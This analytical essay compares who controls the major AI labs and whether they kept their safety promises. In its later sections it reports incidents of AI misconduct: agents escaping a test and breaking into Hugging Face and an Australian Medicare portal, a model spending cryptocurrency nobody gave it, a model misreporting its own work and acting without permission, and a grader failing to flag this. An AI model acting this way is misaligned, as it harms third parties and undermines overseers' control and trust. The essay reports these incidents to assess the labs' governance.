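A chief executive's power had a clear effect on the variability of company results in industries where managers have a lot of room for choice, but almost none where they have little. AI labs, with their quickly changing products and few binding rules, look much more like the industries with a lot of room for choice. Surprisingly, results were no more variable at companies whose chief executives helped to choose new directors, which happened in 40% of the observations. Adams and colleagues had warned that outside directors depend on the chief executive for information about the company anyway. If so, giving someone else the right to appoint directors may achieve little while the leader still controls what they learn.

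### Six checks to make on any lab

1. **Who appoints the board?** Directors who owe their seats to the leader may hesitate to oppose the leader.
2. **Who can dismiss the leader?** The board usually can, but someone may be able to replace the board the next day.
3. **Who holds the votes?** Some shares carry ten votes and others carry none, so a list of owners can mislead.
4. **What must the directors pursue by law?** It also matters who can take them to court if they don't.
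5. **What information reaches them?** A director can't object to a decision that nobody mentioned.
6. **Has anyone used the power?** A power that nobody has tried may not work.

The table covers all of these except information, and shows the position in late 2026.

| Lab and leader | Who appoints the board | Who can dismiss the leader | Who holds the votes | What directors must pursue | Has anyone used the power? |
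|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Altman | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The company's board | The foundation, for appointing directors | On safety, only the mission | Yes, in 2023, but Altman soon returned |
| Anthropic, Amodei | A trust elects four of seven; the founders' share decides the other three | The board | The founders, with 50.1% of general votes | A balance between shareholders, people affected and a public purpose | No |
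| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | Shareholders elect the board of Alphabet, its parent | Alphabet's management | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half | The interests of Alphabet and its shareholders | Not against Hassabis |
| Meta, Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, through his votes | The board, but he can replace it | Zuckerberg has more than half | The interests of Meta and its shareholders | No |
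| xAI, Musk | SpaceX's shareholders, mainly Musk | SpaceX's board, but he can replace it | Musk, through shares with extra votes | The interests of SpaceX and its shareholders | No |
| DeepSeek, Liang | Liang, as majority owner | Nobody inside the company without his consent | Liang | The company's interests under Chinese law | No |

### Labs with one controlling owner

Hassabis is probably the easiest of the six leaders to remove, because he reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. DeepMind spent years asking Google for a separate legal structure, so that one company would not have sole control of very powerful AI. According to the Wall Street Journal, Google ended those talks in 2021. Hassabis's character therefore matters somewhat less than it would if he ran an independent lab, while more depends on the character of Pichai and of the founders, Page and Brin, who together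 can outvote all other shareholders.

Likewise, Alexandr Wang's record at Scale AI is of limited interest at Meta because Zuckerberg can overrule or dismiss him. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg has more than 50% of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. In 2019, about two-thirds of the votes cast by outside shareholders supported appointing an independent chairman, but the proposal failed and Zuckerberg remained chairman.

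Musk's position at xAI is similar. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. He already held most of SpaceX's votes, and the company gave him shares with extra votes before it listed in June. He had no such protection at X.com, whose board replaced him in 2000.

Liang owned about 84% of DeepSeek, according to Chinese company records, before outside investors bought in during 2026. The Chinese government could still overrule him without a seat on the board. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. But the government would intervene for its own reasons, and DeepSeek's users abroad have no say in them.

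An outsider can establish fairly quickly who is in charge in all four cases. OpenAI and Anthropic are harder cases because both have tried to give final authority to people with no financial stake, and only OpenAI's arrangement has faced a real test.

### Five days in November 2023

At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business through a subsidiary. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors, so nobody outside the board could vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and six remained: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Four of them were therefore enough to dismiss the chief executive.

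On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the other four directors had dismissed him. The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours. Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

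Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the directors to reverse the decision, and Altman went to OpenAI's office on Sunday to negotiate. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

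By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Microsoft had said it would have jobs for every employee. Murati and Sutskever signed too, although they had supplied much of the case against Altman, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Nadella told interviewers that Microsoft had the legal rights and the computing power to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

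Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman would return as chief executive and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In return for the outgoing directors' resignations, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board, and Altman agreed to an investigation. A week later Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in 2024.

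### The law firm's review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The firm found that the directors had acted within their authority, but had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman answer their concerns. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

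OpenAI's directors then expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. The review alone does not justify that confidence. "Mandate" is a very high bar, since few executives do anything that leaves a board no choice but to dismiss them. If the directors were free either to dismiss Altman or to keep him, it is still an open question whether they judged him correctly. The summary also does not address the old board's accusation that Altman had not been candid. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

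The finding about safety is also narrower than it sounds. In a podcast two months later, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A director could vote to dismiss him for that without believing any particular product was unsafe. Taylor replied that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues, and pointed to the review.

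OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed conflicting accounts. The affair led to some improvements, including new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline.

### What the dismissal proved

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and they called for governments to regulate AI companies. The events fit this conclusion well, because the dismissal put at risk a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and most employees hoped to take part in it.

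Another possible explanation is that the directors prepared badly. They asked 770 people to accept the loss of a popular leader with one vague sentence of explanation, had no lasting successor ready, and took their most important partner by surprise. If they had published two or three documented examples of deception, they might have kept a good part of the staff. Toner answers that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the directors if he had known what they were planning. She may be right, but that explains only the secrecy before the vote, not why the directors still gave no examples on Saturday, when Altman already knew.

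Altman's supporters think the system worked because the people who knew the company best corrected a small group's serious mistake within a week. Critics usually give this view too little credit. A board can be wrong, and directors who choose their own successors are hard to correct in any other way. But few of the employees who signed the letter had seen the evidence, so we can learn little from their near-unanimity about whether the directors were wrong.

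The only board to try was badly prepared, so this one episode can't settle whether a well-prepared board would have won. It does show that power lay with the staff, who could leave for jobs that Microsoft had promised, and with Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and the computers to run it. Nobody had the votes to remove the directors, so they could have refused to resign, but they might have ended up in charge of a company without staff. Anyone checking a lab's formal powers should therefore also ask what the people on the losing side could do next.

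### OpenAI's structure since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the corporation. Microsoft received a 27% stake, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

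Altman defends the result as useful. According to Sataua, he argues that OpenAI's mission will sometimes call for choices "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and that the company must be free to make them. This is a reasonable aim. An ordinary board that gave up billions in profit to protect strangers would find its decision much harder to defend legally.

However, a structure that frees a leader from shareholders restrains that leader only if someone else can overrule them. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions before they agreed not to oppose the change. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) wanted OpenAI's safety mission to come first, without being weakened by the company's financial interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the details. The table lists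 its main terms and their limits.

| What the agreement provides | How far it goes |
|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Most of the foundation's directors may also sit on the company's board |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission | Directors still have to recognise a decision as one about safety |
| The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even one within the company's own risk limits | The committee has to learn about the problem in time |
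| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but attends its meetings and gets the same regular information | The chair may not see what management keeps from the board |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or of mission, or to weaker rights for itself | The state gets notice rather than a veto |

These terms are better than what existed in 2023. The safety committee can act without dismissing anyone, so a disagreement over one model doesn't have to become a fight over Altman's job. The two states can also go to court, and they have nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Senior people from the company must meet with the California Attorney General's office every quarter, and the office can hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine a major transaction.

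The overlap between the boards is the most serious weakness. When the new structure began, Altman and most of the other directors sat on both. The agreement requires only two foundation directors to stay off the company's board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and, from October 2026, one other. The foundation's power to replace the company's directors is much weaker if those directors would have to vote to replace themselves. OpenAI promised yearly training for people on both boards about their separate duties. That may remind them whose interests to serve, but it doesn't add anyone independent to review their decisions.

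The agreement also lets the foundation's directors give up the special shares on which their control depends, as long as they notify the state first.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen considers the foundation's control "illusory". His reason is that he has seen no sign of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). This slightly overstates the case, since the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but the dismissal lasted only five days and so is weak evidence against him. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the change, saw one benefit in it, which is that directors may consider only the mission when they decide about safety and security.

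Both could be right, because the rule is strict but its enforcement is doubtful. The public will be better able to judge if the safety committee ever blocks a release that Altman wants and the decision holds.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders designed a different check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who own no shares in the company but elect directors to its board. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this arrangement should give the trustees enough independence to balance the public's interests with those of shareholders.

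Anthropic's structure became much easier to examine when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares with no claim on profits. One lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. The other belongs to a company that the seven founders own together, and carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

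According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' shares decide the other three. One of the trust's four seats requires extra approval, so the trust can apparently fill only three by itself. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

The founders have much more voting power than their ownership stakes suggest. Weinberg and Pau report that Amodei owns roughly 2% of the company and that the other founders have similar stakes. If a majority of the founders decides how to use the special share, four people who together own about 8% of the company can win any general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of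 ordinary shareholders. The special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Amodei is easier to remove than Zuckerberg. He needs three other founders to win a shareholder vote, and even if he won, the trust's directors could outvote the rest of the board and dismiss him. But his sister Daniela chairs the board, and the directors would depend largely on executives for information. Weinberg and Pau report that trustees often attend board meetings, which should help.

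The trust's majority has also been shaky. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up most of the board. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, pointed out that one director, Jay Kreps, left on 22 May, a little over five weeks later. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three whom it had not. An anonymous forum writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted that the seat was still empty in October and that the chief executive could break a tie. For more than four months, then, the trust's directors could have lost a vote because Amodei was on the other side. (He could not have broken a tie in which he had a conflict of interest, which would presumably include a vote on his own dismissal.)

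Critics have also questioned the trustees' independence and expertise. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. One trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. There is no sign that he did anything improper, but trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason to avoid antagonizing it. At the time of the filing, the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Kingston had a similar worry before the physicist joined, although he noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

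That criticism would be more serious if the trustees had to judge models themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. Their job is to choose directors, and a physicist and a central banker may be good at that. The drawback is that the trust, unlike OpenAI's safety committee, can't stop a release. It would have to persuade the directors it chose to stop it, or replace them.

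Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose and the interests of people affected, even in decisions about safety. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue them for getting the balance wrong. At a listed company, about $2 million of shares is enough. A person who is harmed by a model but owns no shares can't bring this kind of case.

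The oldest doubt about the trust is whether shareholders can get rid of it. Lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of shareholders could act as a check on the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. They called the trust a "modest experiment". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

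There is a good case for some such override, because the trustees choose their own successors and answer to no voters, so without it nobody could correct a foolish or captured trust. By Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Amazon and Google can't, which protects the trustees against the most obvious commercial pressure. But the pressure that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023 came from a popular chief executive and nearly all of his staff, who had to threaten to leave because they had no votes. An Anthropic chief executive with the same support from co-founders and employees could overrule the trust without anyone resigning.

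## Comparing what the lab promised with what it did

Outsiders can already check many of a lab's public promises against what it later did, whereas they can't know how Anthropic's trustees would behave in a crisis until one happens. A lab's record of keeping its promises is evidence about the whole lab, but it is also evidence about the chief executive, who usually approves the important promises and often decides whether to break them.

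### How to make the comparison

1. List promises that could fail. Nobody can check "we take safety seriously", but anyone can check a promise to publish a safety policy by May.
2. Save the exact words and the date, because labs revise their web pages.
3. Find out what the lab did next, preferably from someone it doesn't control.
4. Record the promise as kept, dropped, changed or not yet tested.
5. Note who announced any change. A lab that explains its own retreat is more candid than one that waits for a journalist to notice.
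6. Estimate what keeping the promise cost. Publishing a document is cheap, while delaying a product can be very expensive.

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually checkable promise to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. A new team would lead the work, using chips that could otherwise have trained or run products. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI said the work would continue across the company, so it may have spent a good deal on safety elsewhere, but no published figures show that it did. On this evidence, OpenAI dropped the promise without announcing it.

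### The models OpenAI held back

OpenAI has a better record on a more recent promise. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous models, has required strong safeguards for any model with "critical" capabilities, even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out such capabilities in Astra, its next model. The company expanded testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

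OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives more detail. In July, a group of the company's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then stopped certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. It restarted one of the larger runs on 28 August.

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise here, and to have put itself at some disadvantage by doing so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list on the stock market, which is an awkward time to fall behind a rival. But OpenAI resumed smaller-scale training after the two weeks, and outsiders can't tell how much computing power sat idle. OpenAI also had to repair its security after a very public break-in, so it might have paused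 some of this work even if it had made no promise.

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it had also become more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

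That same month Altman had told Fortune that he would put safety ahead of investors' interests if he had to choose. Giving up a model days or weeks before its launch is much better evidence of this than the interview. But the model misreported its own work, so a company that cared only about profit might also have shelved it to avoid angering customers. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost perhaps a month or two. Shelving a model that customers loved and that endangered only other people would be stronger evidence.

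### Nineteen reports of misbehaving agents

In early September 2026, journalists reported that OpenAI's agents had been misbehaving on the public internet. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a dormant wiki that agents had filled with posts. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents and that it would publish a framework "in upcoming weeks".

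OpenAI kept that promise quickly. On 16 September it published six reports and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). These were the first reports under the new framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later the total had reached 19.

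Some of OpenAI's disclosures include embarrassing details that a company interested only in good publicity would have left out. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The AI model that graded its work did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the responses correct. In another test, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that nobody had given it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

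The timing reflects less well on OpenAI. All four incidents added in October had happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. The delay was mainly a failure of monitoring, since OpenAI couldn't disclose incidents it hadn't noticed. It has shown some signs of improvement. OpenAI says it now monitors all such training and testing, and it published a report on a 6 October incident within ten days.

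OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. One of its reviews covered billions of test and training runs, so 19 reports could mean that serious misbehaviour is very rare, or that OpenAI published a small selection. An outside evaluator with access to the internal list could find out which.

### The Medicare portal

One incident involved the Australian government, whose documents let readers check OpenAI's timing independently. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament.

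| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email |
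| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a security flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the incident |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The 29 days matter more for judging its candour, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

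OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information, and it offered a briefing. It may also have needed time to separate this incident from many others. Officials were slow too, taking nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. But OpenAI had sent its warning about a breach by its own agent to an address meant for tips from the public.

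It is hard to show that the delay broke a promise. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers security flaws the company finds in other people's systems, lists circumstances in which the company may make a flaw public, but allows exceptions. A lab can follow a policy this loose and still leave a government uninformed for a month. Outsiders who read the policy beforehand would have seen how little it guaranteed.

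### Three dismissed safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not say what they had disclosed.

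Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models. The researchers wrote in their letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

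Both sides have an interest in their own version, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so the company may have enforced an ordinary rule. But the rule gives whoever grants authorisation wide discretion over what counts as misconduct. If Korbak only answered METR's questions frankly, his dismissal seriously weakens OpenAI's claim to welcome outside scrutiny. METR could help by saying what he told it, if its agreement with OpenAI allows that.

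In late August, METR published a detailed report on the break-in. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because a lab that wanted to hide the break-in would be unlikely to invite an evaluator to write about it. Even so, safety staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may now say less to evaluators, whatever OpenAI intended.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back those shares. This doesn't prove that he lied, because executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read closely. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the agreements.

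### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, which could have been extremely expensive. In 2026 it replaced the pledge and said it would only consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. One expert reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular assessment of AI companies, judged that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

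Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise and received credit for it. Anthropic published the change itself, so the promise should be recorded as changed and disclosed. The company deserves some credit for that candour, but the public benefits most from a promise when it becomes inconvenient to keep.

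The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) comments that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

A promise to stop only if everyone else stops is much weaker than it sounds. If a lab has four rivals and each independently has a 50% chance of agreeing to stop, all four will agree only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). In the other 94% of cases, the lab can carry on without breaking its promise.

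Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) note in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, hacked into outside firms from supposedly secure internal environments. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September. It explained in its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

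Anthropic could have blamed only the error, but it also judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. That admission hardly helps a company selling those models. However, this was Anthropic's assessment of itself, and British government testers reported a separate case. Axios reported that in August, after the first disclosure, Anthropic still insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI did more in response to its own break-in, though that incident may also have been more serious.

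### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American labs have made fewer promises that would cost them much to keep, but some are easy to check.

| Lab | Promise | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | In July 2023 it promised the White House to report publicly on the abilities and limits of significant new models | It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a short safety report | Kept late |
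| Meta | In February 2025 it said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce | The index's reviewers found in 2026 that it had retreated from its pause commitments | Changed |
| xAI | In February 2025 it promised a final version of its safety policy within three months | It published one that August | Kept about three months late |

Google's explanation was that the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental, but this is less convincing because the public could already use it. Sixty British politicians later accused Google in an open letter of breaking its word. Google did publish the report, so the episode is modest evidence of carelessness rather than deceit. The reviewers' more serious criticism of Google DeepMind was that it was unclear who inside the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

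Meta's promise is the most consequential of the three, and keeping it could have meant abandoning an expensive model. But nobody outside Meta knows whether a model came close to the limit, so the company may have weakened the promise without ever having to act on it. The reviewers also objected that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases. That power would mean little anyway, because Zuckerberg can replace the directors.

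xAI's promise was the cheapest, since it only had to finish a document. Missing that deadline is a bad sign for harder promises. The reviewers credited the finished policy with some useful work on identifying risks, but found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

### What outside ratings measure

Few people have time to compare every promise with what happened, so many will rely on ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published its fourth AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include outside testing, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

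Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each covering the areas they knew. The institute turned the letters into numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged them within each area and then averaged the six area scores. The table shows the overall results and the results in three of the areas for the six labs discussed here.

| Lab | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
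|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could escape human control. The low marks are plausible, since no lab has shown it could control such a system.

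Small differences in the table deserve little attention. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, yet one sentence in the index gives the company a C+. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is too wide to be explained by these problems.

The index relies mainly on what companies publish, and the institute says it must assume that official reports are truthful. A lab that describes its safeguards well can therefore outscore one that has good safeguards but says little about them. For the first time since the index began, xAI didn't return the institute's questionnaire, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing answers may have contributed to the fall, although the reviewers also found serious gaps in xAI's testing.

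The institute also has its own agenda. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement the institute organised against building superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's questionnaire, but two indicators can't account for the difference between a C+ and an F. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and his lab still failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns customers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

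The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, before the break-ins, the pauses and the dismissals. The reviewers had criticised OpenAI for completing outside tests only after many employees were using a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* now describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. In the next edition, the reviewers can check whether OpenAI has followed this process.

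Stanford's narrower index scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists IBM at the top with 95, and xAI and the image company Midjourney at the bottom with 14 each.

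The fall in the average overstates how much less transparent the companies became. Four companies were new to the index, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. If the average for all 13 companies was 40, the other nine must have averaged about 48, so the newcomers account for nearly half of the drop. The researchers also changed the indicators and made some stricter. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31, a drop large enough to suggest that the company did become more secretive.

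Disclosure is also different from safety, since a lab could score 100 by disclosing everything about a dangerous model. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models but scored only 32, because it discloses little about how it made them.

### What disclosure and whistleblower laws require

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

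- publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators;
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
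- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their framework;
- give staff an anonymous way to report dangers.

The law also forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. Fines go up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although a public case could hurt it in other ways.

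SB 53 probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers has tighter deadlines. According to The Next Web, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, counted from when they become aware of the incident. If the code covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI was more than three weeks late. But these reports go to officials rather than the public, and the code's categories do not include misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm.

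The whistleblower protection may not have helped the three researchers either. METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so SB 53 doesn't clearly protect employees who disclose information to METR. This gap matters if labs want outsiders to rely on evaluators.

Companies can also dispute what their own frameworks require. A framework that only the company can interpret is a poor basis for trust, even if the law requires the company to follow it. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework demanded. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

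Keeping a legally binding promise is weaker evidence of a leader's character than keeping a voluntary one, because a dishonest leader may also keep it to avoid a court case. The public is still better off when the promise is binding, because the lab is more likely to keep it.

The rules are likely to tighten. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work on federal incident reporting in October. The task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Three bills in Congress would go further by letting the government block dangerous models, but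 none has become law.

### What opinion polls measure

Polls are the most widely quoted evidence about trust in AI companies and their leaders. The 2026 Pew and CNBC polls, in which tech leaders did badly, were about people, while two earlier surveys were about companies.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|

| Bentley University and Gallup, May 2025 | About 3,000 US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% had some or a lot |
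| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |

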